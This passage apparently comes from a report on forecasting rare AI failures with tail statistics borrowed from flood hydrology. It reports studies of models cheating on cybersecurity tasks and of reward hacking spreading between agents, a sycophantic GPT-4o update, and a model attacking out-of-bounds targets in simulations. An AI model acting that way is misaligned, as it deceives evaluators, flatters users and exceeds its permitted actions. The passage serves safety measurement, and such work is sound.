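A fresh set of 1,000 queries would quickly expose training on the evaluation set, because the fresh queries would still have their old, higher scores. But it would usually not reveal that the riskiest one in 10,000 queries had been left out, because it takes about 30,000 queries to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them.

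Patching only the worst evaluation queries distorts the forecast even more. Suppose the developer makes the ten highest-scoring queries out of 1,000 completely safe without affecting any others. The queries ranked 11th to 20th then become the top ten. Their scores are close together, but the method assigns them the same tenfold range of rarity as before, so scores appear to rise very slowly as queries get rarer. If the original scores lay exactly on the example's line, the new forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 0.00002, roughly a thousandth of the true value.

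Keeping test items private helps keep them out of training data. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests from the security company Gray Swan, uses private items for this reason. A developer can also set aside queries that nobody may use for training.

### Filters, serving faults and other agents

A filter that blocks 99% of bad responses, whatever the query, divides every elicitation probability by 100, so no query can exceed 0.01. A line fitted to the new scores doesn't account for this limit, and in the example it gives 0.16 for ten billion queries when the true value is 0.006. Real filters probably block bad responses to some queries more reliably than others. If attackers find a wording that the filter never catches, queries with that wording keep their old probabilities, and the forecast may be too low instead.

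A serving fault can make a model less safe while making the forecast more reassuring. Suppose that 1% of replies come from a faulty server, on which every query has a 0.001 chance of producing the behavior. This adds 0.00001 to every query's overall probability, and expected bad responses rise from 1.3 to about 11 per million. The riskiest queries' probabilities barely change, since they were already far above 0.00001, but scores at the lower end of the fit rise more. This flattens the line and lowers the forecast for ten billion queries from 0.58 to 0.15.

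The same instructions can also affect models differently. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks, with and without instructions not to cheat. The strictest instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. With 1,518 runs in total, each model tried each task only once per prompt, so chance may explain some of these increases. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions toward probing the test infrastructure, so a developer who scored only web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

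For agents that work in teams, the surroundings include other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models on reward hacking (cheating on a task to pass an automated check). Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. When those agents then got a new problem with an empty shared record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record.

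Connecting agents that used to work alone can change their failure rate without any change to the model or the user's request. It also makes their failures dependent on each other. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Scores from agents tested one at a time would be a poor basis for forecasting failures in such a network, even if the tasks were identical.

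### Four updates that went wrong

The best-documented incidents involve behaviors common enough for users to notice, so they aren't examples of failed forecasts of rare behaviors. They still show how updates get past testing and how long detection can take.

**OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025.** The update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. It tried too hard to please users, including by validating their doubts and fueling their anger. OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. If so, testing each change separately would not have been enough to reveal the problem.

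OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and launched anyway. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

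In July 2025, xAI's Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X, produced antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had unexpectedly added outdated instructions. xAI saw undesired responses the next morning, and the update was live for 16 hours before the company temporarily disabled the bot. The AI news site The Decoder reports that xAI blamed the system prompt, not the underlying model. Evaluation scores collected under the intended prompt would have been out of date within minutes of the update, although the model's weights were the same.

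Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the code update contributed, because xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

In August and September 2025, three separate infrastructure faults at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) adds that users' complaints at first looked like normal variation in performance.

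The faults began in early August. Anthropic announced on September 12, more than a month later, that it had found the causes and deployed mitigations, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). The Decoder reports that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes made to the software around the model in March and April 2026.

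| Change | Time in use | Results of internal tests |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 (34 days) | Slightly worse answers, much less waiting |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 (15 days) | Passed code reviews and automated tests |
| Instruction to write shorter replies | April 16 to April 20 (4 days) | No decline over several weeks of testing |

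The lower reasoning effort was a deliberate tradeoff that Anthropic reversed after complaints. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so an evaluation that starts a new session for every query could not trigger it. Unrelated internal experiments also hid the bug from staff, and finding its cause took more than a week. The instruction to write less looked harmless until Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

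Anthropic also explains that the changes affected different parts of its traffic at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Users can notice a drop in the quality of code they work with every day, but they are much less likely to notice that a one-in-a-million failure has become ten times as common, especially if each user sees it at most once.

### Whether failure rates carry over between models

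An old ChatGPT model's rates of common misbehavior predicted its successor's about as well as OpenAI's simulation did. Tests of AI agents suggest that other rates can change much more. The reward hacking benchmark in Gray Swan's tracker measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. The next table compares several pairs of models, and some of its figures come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

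| Models | Cheating rates | Ratio | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.1% and 0.8% | 1.4 | Same generation |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon | 18.6% and 8.0% | 2.3 | Same generation |
| Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.1% and 4.1% | 3.4 | Successive versions |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon | 62.8% and 8.0% | 7.9 | Different generation and product line |

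The comparison between the two Opus models is the closest to a simple update. A forecast that reused the older model's rate would have been about 3.4 times too high, though that ratio is uncertain because the 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The largest ratio in the table is weak evidence about updates because Google's Flash models are designed to be fast and cheap, so the comparison combines changes in generation, size and purpose. The tracker also measures average rates on a fixed set of scenarios, and two models with similar averages can have very different tails.

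An update can make a model safer in one setting and more dangerous in another. When OpenAI replayed ordinary coding tasks, its monitor flagged about half as many serious actions by GPT-6 Astra as by GPT-5.6 Sol. But *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than Sol did in simulated cybersecurity evaluations. AISI had turned off the classifiers designed to block such activity, so its result doesn't describe the complete product. Still, a developer who applied the improvement on coding tasks to every kind of query would have wrongly expected Astra to attack these targets less often than Sol.

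Habits can also pass from one model to the next without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that its models increasingly used words such as "goblin" in metaphors. The habit came partly from a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so mentions per response were about 78 times as common with that personality as without it.

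The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that personality. OpenAI noticed the habit in November 2025 and retired the personality in March 2026, after finding the connection between them. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, but its training began before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

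Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count, so OpenAI could track them across all of its traffic. A rare harmful behavior could spread in the same way and be much harder to trace. The case also shows that an update can affect more than the kind of query it was meant for.

### How much of the old record to keep

*Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies* recommends an updated flood model for rivers that people have physically altered. The simplest way for an AI developer to update a forecast is to discard all scores from before the change, but this leaves a shorter record.

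A compromise is to give the old data less weight. Suppose a developer has one forecast from old scores and another from new ones, with independent random errors of variance v₁ and v₂. If the update has shifted the old forecast by an amount b, the weight on the old forecast that minimizes the mean squared error is

w = v₂/(v₁ + v₂ + b²)

If there is no shift and the two forecasts have equal variances, they should get equal weight. In the running example, squaring every probability shifts the scores by 3.9 steps, where each step is a factor of 2.7 in rarity. If each forecast has a typical random error of three steps, this shift lowers the best weight on the old forecast to 27%. A shift of ten steps lowers it to 8%, so the developer might as well discard the old scores.

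The developer doesn't know b until it tests the new system. A hydrologist might estimate b from a physical model of the dam. An AI developer can measure b by rerunning old queries, so weighting is most useful for evidence that can't be repeated, such as incidents that users of an old model reported.

### Rescoring old queries on the new system

Rescoring the entire evaluation set would avoid the problem of outdated scores, but it can be expensive. If each elicitation probability takes 10,000 responses to estimate, 100,000 queries require a billion responses. A developer can instead rescore a sample to decide whether the other scores are still usable:

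1. Choose old queries at random, and add the highest-scoring ones and any known attacks as a separate group.
2. Score them on both the old and new systems, using the same prompts, filters, tools and serving software that users will have.
3. Compare the changes across kinds of query and across low and high scores.
4. Score fresh queries from the same source that nobody has used for training.

The old system needs new scores too, because the highest scores are often high partly by luck. Suppose 1,000 queries all have an elicitation probability of 0.001, and the developer samples 1,000 responses to each. The top ten queries would typically have at least four failures each. On a second run of the same system, those ten would average one failure each. A developer who compared the new system only with the original scores would conclude that the update had made those queries at least four times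 safer, even if it had changed nothing.

The results determine what the developer can do with the rest of the old scores.

| Result | Use of the old scores |
|---|---|
| Almost no change in any group | Keep them |
| About the same change in score for every query | Move the old line by that amount |
| Different changes for different queries | Fit a new line to new scores |
| Fresh queries score clearly higher than the old ones | Replace the evaluation set |

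The average change isn't enough, because queries that become more dangerous have a disproportionate effect on the tail. Suppose the changes in score follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and don't depend on the old score. On a straight tail whose line has slope a, the whole tail moves by

μ + |a|s²/2

In the running example, |a| is 5.7. Suppose an update lowers scores by 0.69 on average, as squaring every probability would, but the changes have a standard deviation of 0.5. The average change shifts the tail by −0.69 and the spread shifts it by +0.71, so the tail barely moves and the forecast for 100,000 queries should stay at about 0.017.

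The update would also change which queries are riskiest. The new worst query in 100,000 would typically have ranked around one in 1,800 before the update made it more dangerous. Rescoring only the old top ten could therefore show a large improvement while missing the queries that replaced them, so the random sample is necessary.

Even if 1,000 randomly sampled queries all change by the same amount, up to 0.3% of all queries could have changed differently (at 95% confidence), which is 30 million in a deployment of ten billion. The test also covers only the conditions in which the developer runs it. Rescoring in new sessions would have shown no change from the Claude Code bug, however many queries Anthropic had used.

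## How should the uncertainty of a tail forecast be stated?

If a million independent queries produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about three per million, or 3,000 per billion. To lower the bound to one per billion, the developer would need about three billion queries without a failure. A single failure in the million would raise the bound only to 4.7 per million, so a test with no failures doesn't support a much stronger claim than a test with one.

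Even if the fitted line is exactly right, about 63% of deployments of n queries include at least one query above the one-in-n level that Jones and colleagues use as their forecast, so that level is a poor safety limit. To get a limit that only 5% of deployments exceed, the developer has to extend the line to a deployment about 20 times as large. In the running example, this raises the figure for 100,000 queries from 0.017 to 0.088, and the figure for ten billion from 0.58 to 0.73.

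### Four sources of uncertainty

Even the higher limit is correct only if the fitted line is correct. A tail forecast can be wrong for four reasons, and the usual intervals account for only some of them.

| Source of error | Confidence interval for the one-in-n level | Predictive interval for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the deployment | Not covered | Covered |
| Noise in the evaluation set | Covered | Covered |
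| Choice of tail model | Covered only if the analyst lets the tail's shape vary | Covered only if the analyst lets the tail's shape vary |
| Change in the queries or the model | Not covered | Not covered |

A 95% confidence interval is constructed so that, over many repeated evaluations, it would contain the true one-in-n level 95% of the time. That level depends only on the model and its query mix, while the riskiest query in a particular deployment also depends on which queries happen to arrive. If the developer knew the example's line exactly, the confidence interval would shrink to the single value 0.017, but the riskiest of 100,000 queries would still fall between 0.007 and 0.088 in nine deployments out of ten.

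A predictive interval describes the worst query itself, so it is usually the more relevant of the two for a release decision. It still assumes that deployment queries come from the same mix as the evaluation queries and go to the same system. The developer can only state those assumptions next to the interval or repeat the calculation under specific alternatives, such as a tenfold rise in one kind of query.

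### Plugging in the best fit

The simplest way to make a forecast is to treat the parameters that best fit the data as true, but this can produce forecasts that nobody should believe. If a million queries produce no failures, the best-fitting failure rate is zero, so the forecast is no failures in any number of queries, even a billion.

The alternative is a predictive distribution, which averages the forecasts from all plausible parameter values and gives more weight to values that fit the data better. This requires a prior, which is the weight given to each possible value before seeing the data. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 starts out equally likely, a million test queries without a failure imply a 99.9% chance of at least one failure in the next billion. If instead every factor of ten between one in a trillion and 1 starts out equally likely, the chance is 52%. The test results can't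 show which prior is better, because the two differ mainly in the weight they give to failure rates too low for the test to detect. A developer who reports either figure should report the prior too.

Averaging matters even more for a fitted tail. Suppose scores above a threshold follow a Gumbel tail, so that the chance of exceeding the threshold by more than z is e^(−z/σ). Each increase of σ in z then makes exceedance about 2.7 times rarer. If the best estimate of σ is 1, the chance of exceeding the threshold by more than 10 is about one in 22,000. Now suppose σ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The chance is practically zero if σ is 0.5 and about one in 790 if it is 1.5, so the average is 14 times the chance calculated from the best estimate alone. The errors don't cancel because a tiny probability can rise much more than it can fall.

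With k scores above the threshold, and a standard prior that favors no particular scale for σ, the average has a simple form:

(1 + z/(kσ̂))^(−k)

where σ̂, the best-fit value, is the average height of those scores above the threshold. This is the formula for a heavy tail with ξ = 1/k. Each candidate curve has a light tail, but uncertainty about which one is right makes the forecast's tail heavy. (Koutsoyiannis obtained a heavy tail for rainfall in the same way, by letting the rate of decline vary between periods.) The next table shows how much the averaging matters.

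| Plug-in chance that a score above the threshold goes this high | Predictive chance, 10 scores | Predictive chance, 50 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 9.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 190 | 1 in 650 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 5,900 | 1 in 200,000 |

The two methods nearly agree for levels close to the data, so a developer could check the plug-in forecast there and find nothing wrong. But with ten scores, the plug-in figure in the last row is too low by a factor of 170. The same averaging shortened the Bayesian return periods for the Venezuelan rain.

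In the running example, plugging in the best fit gave 0.088 as the limit that 5% of deployments of 100,000 queries would exceed. But if the developer estimated σ from ten scores above the one-in-100 level, deployments would exceed limits set this way about 24% of the time. Deployments would exceed limits set from the predictive distribution 5% of the time, and in this example that limit is 0.34. The same ten scores can therefore support a figure of 0.017, 0.088 or 0.34, depending on what the number is meant to represent. Even the 0.34 limit depends on the assumptions that the one-in-100 level is exact and the tail is Gumbel.

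### Bootstrap and Bayesian intervals

A developer can use the bootstrap to estimate the noise in an evaluation set without much theory. The developer draws 1,000 queries at random from a set of 1,000, putting each one back after drawing it, so some queries appear several times and others not at all. The developer then refits the line to the new set and repeats both steps thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting forecasts gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

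Resampling works well for averages but less well for the most extreme values. About 37% of the resampled sets leave out the riskiest query, and none contains a riskier one. If a dangerous kind of query is missing from the evaluation, it is missing from every resampled set, so the interval can be misleadingly narrow. Drawing related queries (such as rewordings of one jailbreak) separately treats them as independent evidence, so the developer should draw or omit each group as a whole.

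A parametric bootstrap avoids the ceiling by generating artificial scores from the fitted curve, some of which will be higher than any in the data. But it assumes that the curve has the right shape. If the true tail is heavier, the artificial data will be wrong in the same way as the original forecast.

Bayesian methods produce a large sample of plausible parameter values, from which an analyst can calculate intervals and the predictive distribution. In *Bayesian Characterization of Uncertainties Surrounding Fluvial Flood Hazard Estimates*, Sharma, Ghimire and colleagues (2020) did this for water levels at nine river gauges in Nepal, each with roughly 40 to 50 years of data. They fitted GEV distributions and kept 90,000 sets of parameter values. To find where the uncertainty came from, they also compared three priors and two models, one stationary and one whose typical level varied with sea-surface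 temperatures in the Indian Ocean.

Sharma and colleagues found that uncertainty about the parameters mattered more than the choice of model or prior, and that ignoring the uncertainties could bias the expected flood hazard. The first result is limited because both models used the GEV and the comparison included no other family of curves. They also acknowledge that their scenarios don't cover every possibility. Because the GEV leaves ξ free, much of what other studies would count as a choice of tail model appears here as parameter uncertainty.

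### Comparing several tails

An analyst who has fixed the tail type in advance can at least repeat the forecast with other types. The next table does this for 100,000 queries in the running example, varying ξ while holding the one-in-100 level and σ fixed. It uses the best fit, so noise in the evaluation set would add to the differences between forecasts.

| Tail of the elicitation scores | Worst-query risk that 5% of deployments exceed | Chance that some query exceeds 0.5 |
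|---|---|---|
| Bounded (ξ = −0.2) | 0.0015 | 0 |
| Gumbel (ξ = 0) | 0.088 | 0.004% |
| Heavy (ξ = 0.2) | 0.94 | 46% |

Ten scores are too few to distinguish between these tails. When ξ is near zero, the standard error of its estimate from k scores is roughly 1/√k, or about 0.3 with ten scores. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 400 scores, all extreme enough for the theory to apply, so the evaluation set might need tens of thousands of queries.

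One response is to average over the tails as well. With equal weights, the chance that some query exceeds 0.5 is about 15%. That may be a reasonable number to use for a decision, but nearly all of it comes from the heavy tail, and the weights are mostly the analyst's opinion when the data provide so little evidence. Reporting all three rows lets readers apply their own weights.

### What a much longer record can fix

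Hydrologists have used simulations to test how much additional data would help. In *Exploring Modelling Assumptions and their Impact on Extreme Discharges*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Taylor (2023) studied the Meuse, which flows through France and Belgium to the Netherlands. A physically based climate model generated 1,040 years of simulated weather, and a hydrological model converted it into river flows.

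Taylor fitted GEV and Gumbel distributions to flood data from six locations. With 1,040 years of data instead of 65, the confidence interval for the 100-year flood was 70% to 89% narrower with the GEV and 75% to 85% narrower with the Gumbel. This roughly matches the simple theory that an interval's width usually shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so 16 times as much data should make it 75% narrower.

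Even with 1,040 years of data, the GEV and Gumbel estimates still differed by 3% to 14%, and two common ways of fitting the same distribution differed by up to 9%. These differences are modest, but the 100-year flood lies well inside a 1,040-year record. Estimating a 100,000-year flood would again mean extrapolating by a factor of about 100.

A more serious problem was that the simulation contained few extreme summer floods. Ignoring the seasons changed the estimates from the simulated flows by no more than 2%, but in the historical data for the Meuse it produced underestimates of up to 24% and overestimates of up to 22%. The long simulated record made the estimates precise, but the interval didn't account for differences between the simulated river and the real one. A developer who uses a language model to write a million test queries faces the same risk, because the interval will describe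 the kinds of query the generator tends to write.

### Return periods when the risk changes

Hydrologists have also had to decide what a return period means when the annual probability changes. If p_x is the probability of a flood above some level in year x, counted from today, the expected waiting time for the first such flood is

T = Σ x · p_x · (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_{x−1})

summed over all future years. Each term is a waiting time multiplied by the chance that the first flood comes after exactly that long. When p never changes, the sum is 1/p, the ordinary return period.

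This definition needs a forecast for every future year. Suppose the annual probability is 1% today and rises steadily to 2% in 50 years. The expected wait is about 55 years if the probability keeps rising at the same rate, and about 60 if it stops at 2%. Griffin, Vesuviano and Stewart point out in *Have trends changed over time?* that the return period can be infinite if the probability falls fast enough. For example, a flood whose annual probability starts at 1% and shrinks by a fiftieth every year has only about a 39% chance of ever happening.

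Design-life risk is usually more useful. It is the chance of at least one exceedance during the L years that a structure has to last:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_L)

If the annual probability rises from 1% to 2%, the risk over 50 years is 53%, compared with about 40% if it stays at 1%. What happens after year 50 doesn't affect the 50-year risk.

An AI developer can likewise state the chance of at least one serious failure before the model's planned retirement. Suppose the expected number of failures is 0.01 in the first month and doubles every month as traffic grows. The risk over six months is 47%, whereas it would be 6% if the first month's rate held.

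Hydrologists also distinguish between years that contain a flood and floods themselves. In 1949 Walter Langbein published a formula connecting the two:

1/T = 1 − exp(−1/ARI)

The average recurrence interval (ARI) is the average time between floods above a given level, and the return period T is the average time between years with at least one such flood. For rare floods, the two differ by only about half a year. But a flood that happens once a year on average appears in only 63% of years, because some years have two or more and others have none. Likewise, in tail forecasts, an event that happens once every n queries on average appears in 63% of deployments of n queries.

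The formula assumes that exceedances arrive independently at a constant rate. In *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion*, Dell'Aira, Cancelliere and Meier (2025) show that it still holds when the rate changes over time, as long as the analyst calculates both T and ARI from the changing rate. Both then depend on the starting year. The formula also holds for a mixed population of independent causes, whose rates add up. If two query types are each expected to exceed a limit 0.5 times in a deployment, the chance of at least one exceedance is again 63%.

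Clustering does change the formula. When the number of exceedances per year varies more or less than it would if they arrived independently, Dell'Aira and colleagues need a more general relationship, of which Langbein's is a limiting case. Suppose that dangerous queries always arrive ten at a time, perhaps because people copy a jailbreak from the same web page, and that a deployment can expect one such query on average. The chance of any arriving is only about 10%, but if any do, there will be at least ten. A forecast that gives only the average number, or only the chance of at least one, is therefore incomplete.

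### Wider intervals from more complex models

Serinaldi and Kilsby argue in *Stationarity is undead* that adding a trend to a model because conditions may be changing often doesn't make the estimate more credible, even if the interval widens to reflect the extra uncertainty. They revisited three published examples of nonstationary flood models, for rivers in North Carolina, New Jersey and the northern Great Plains, and added confidence intervals to the original estimates.

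They argue that a nonstationary model assumes its pattern of change will hold for the whole life of the structure. That may be reasonable if the pattern comes from a known mechanism. If the analyst chose it because it fitted past floods, the choice adds uncertainty, which an interval calculated as if the pattern were correct leaves out. Such an interval can be wider than a stationary model's and still be centered in the wrong place. When the pattern is uncertain, they recommend a stationary model with an interval that allows for long runs of wet or dry years.

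Griffin and colleagues examined how estimates changed as records grew at 73 British river gauges where people had done little to alter the catchment. The parameters of stationary models tended to settle down as data accumulated, whereas one more year could "vastly change" those of nonstationary models. An analyst can use this instability as a warning sign. If each new year moves the estimate far outside the previous year's interval, that interval was too narrow, even if it looked wide.

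Stable estimates can still be wrong. A stationary model fitted to a long record can be stable because new data hardly affect it, even when the river has changed. Griffin and colleagues found that at some English gauges, estimates from the full record were up to twice those from its first 20 years. Serinaldi and Kilsby's advice therefore seems strongest where nobody knows why floods are changing, and weakest for an AI developer who has just changed the model on a known date.

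### Checking intervals against outcomes

The most direct way to test predictive intervals is to count how often they contain the outcome. The developer scores a large pool of queries, sets most of them aside to stand in for deployment, and uses the rest to make a forecast with a 90% predictive interval. If the developer repeats this with many separate evaluation and deployment sets, about 90% of the outcomes should fall inside their intervals. Jones and colleagues published their forecasts without intervals, so those forecasts can't be tested this way.

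Counting how many intervals contain the outcome is informative only with many forecasts. With 20 forecasts, correct 90% intervals would usually contain 16 to 20 of the outcomes, but many sets of intervals that are too narrow would too. A developer needs about 70 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of noticing that "90%" intervals really contain only 80% of outcomes. Safety limits are even harder to check. To show with 95% confidence that deployments exceed a limit no more than 5% of the time, a developer needs 59 forecasts in a row where the deployment stays within the limit. To show that they exceed it no more than 1% of the time, the developer needs 299.

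Developers also have fewer chances to test long extrapolations. A pool of 100,000 queries allows nine separate tests from 1,000 queries to 10,000, but only one from 1,000 to 90,000. Good coverage in the short tests doesn't establish good coverage in the long one, because errors from a wrong slope or a curved tail grow with distance. The developer should therefore report coverage separately for each distance and state that it is unknown beyond the longest test.

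Overestimates and underestimates also need separate counts. If a set of 90% intervals misses 10% of the time but every miss is an underestimate, the overall miss rate is correct, but the true value exceeds the upper limit twice as often as it should. The size of the misses matters too. In the tests on dangerous information, the log-normal method tended to underestimate more often and by a larger amount than the Gumbel-tail method.

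A scoring rule can combine frequency and size. Let L be a limit that outcomes should exceed 5% of the time, and y the outcome, both on the scale of elicitation scores. The penalty is

- 0.95 × (y − L) if the outcome is above the limit
- 0.05 × (L − y) if it is below

An underestimate gets 19 times the penalty of an overestimate of the same size. A forecaster still can't do well by always naming an enormous limit, because the small penalties for overestimates add up. The average penalty is lowest when the forecaster names the level that outcomes exceed 5% of the time.

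### When the estimate is low but confidence is too

Coverage tests work for repeated, measurable outcomes, but for the worst failures, developers often have to judge the risk of something that has never happened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses words such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely" in its main claims about serious misalignment in the company's models. It concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low.

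The evaluation group METR reviewed that part of the report in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

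A reader can consistently agree with a risk estimate and distrust the method behind it. Suppose an analyst starts with a 5% suspicion that a model is dangerous, and that a safe model would pass an evaluation 99% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the suspicion to 0.3%. If a dangerous model would pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers it only to 4.1%. The analyst may call the risk low in both cases, but in the second case that judgment rests almost entirely on the initial 5% suspicion. A risk estimate should therefore come with an estimate of how likely the method would have been to detect a high risk.

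Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers say it redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed during the publication process.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, examined the risks of AI systems doing AI research and drew on much more non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

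Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even for the next few months. Cotra also objects that AI companies rarely make standardized claims about risk that others can clearly verify or falsify. If a developer calls a risk "low", others can count how often that description turns out to be right only if the developer says what probability it stands for, what period it covers, and which events would count against it.

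A rating can also stay the same while the evidence behind it gets weaker. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a personal blog post about the report from a security perspective, describes Anthropic as keeping its rating for automated research at "low" but with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Models now score too close to the maximum for those tests to tell them apart.

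## What can support or replace extrapolation?

Developers can measure some rare failures more directly and make others easier to forecast. Each method addresses a different weakness of a tail forecast and has its own requirements.

| Method | Weakness it addresses | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling of responses | A query fails too rarely to measure by rerunning it | An altered model that fails in the same ways |
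| Importance sampling of queries | Too few test queries fail | The probability of each query in deployment |
| Sequential simulation | Failures are too rare to reach directly | A graded measure of near misses |
| Forecastability training | The tail's shape misleads the forecast | Training queries that include the dangerous kinds |
| Pooling | Too few extreme scores | Similar models or query populations |
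| Measurement after release | Deployment differs from the evaluation | Failures that the developer can detect and can afford to let happen |

### Importance sampling of responses

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event using samples in which the event is common. Suppose a model gives response x to a query with probability P(x), and an altered, less safe copy gives it with probability Q(x). Let h(x) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it is not. The developer samples k responses from the altered copy and estimates the original model's elicitation probability as

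p̂ = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Each response has a weight of P/Q. If the original model produces harmful responses once in 10,000 responses and the copy produces them 20% of the time, each harmful response from the copy counts on average as 1/2,000 of a failure. In 500 responses, the copy would produce about 100 harmful ones. Adding their weights and dividing by 500 gives the correct estimate of 0.0001. The original model would have a 5% chance of producing even one harmful response in 500.

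*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* builds the altered copy by finding the direction in a model's internal activations that separates harmful from harmless requests, then partly removing it, which makes the model refuse less. A copy that differs too much from the original would produce erratic weights, so the method blends the two models' probabilities or lets the copy write only the opening of a response before the original takes over.

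With equal weights, the 500 responses in the example would give an error of about 9%, and direct sampling would need over a million responses to match that. The paper reports only a 10- to 20-fold reduction in samples. Real weights vary, and the benchmark also limited what the test could show, since 10,000 direct samples contain only about one failure when the failure probability is 0.0001.

The method can give badly wrong estimates if the altered copy rarely or never fails in some of the ways the original does. Suppose the original has two routes to failure, each with probability 0.00005, and the copy takes the first 20% of the time and the second once in a million responses. The estimate would be correct on average over many samples, but almost every sample of 500 would miss the second route and give about half the true value, with no sign of a problem. In the rare sample that included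 one failure by the second route, that single response would have a weight of 50 and push the estimate to about 0.1, 1,000 times too high.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They train the altered copy to fail more often while penalizing it for drifting too far from the original. They tested the method on over 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. In their most verifiable tests, which depended on whether particular tokens appeared, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for the rarest events, but the errors were still large. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of 16.

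These methods improve the scores that go into a tail forecast, but they don't help extrapolate from those scores. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that importance sampling causes many failures by design, which could be dangerous if the failures are severe. A developer can delete a harmful answer but would need a secure environment to test an agent with access to real systems.

### Importance sampling of queries

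The same formula works when the query is the random part. P(x) is then the probability that a user sends query x, and Q(x) is the probability that the tester does.

Much of this work builds on a 2024 study by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They estimated how often a random input makes a tiny language model choose a particular next token, when the true probability is between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each method to about 65,000 runs of the model, so plain sampling would usually have found no examples. Importance sampling did best, ahead of methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolate from it.

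ARC still sees a use for extrapolating from activations, because a search can fail to find any input that causes the behavior. Its example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input with a particular code is practically impossible, but estimating how often that code appears is easy if the codes behave like random numbers. The experiments are far from real use, since the models had at most four layers and the inputs were made of independently chosen tokens.

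*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to nine templates for school math problems, each with about 100,000 versions that differed in names and numbers. Failures clustered around particular values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

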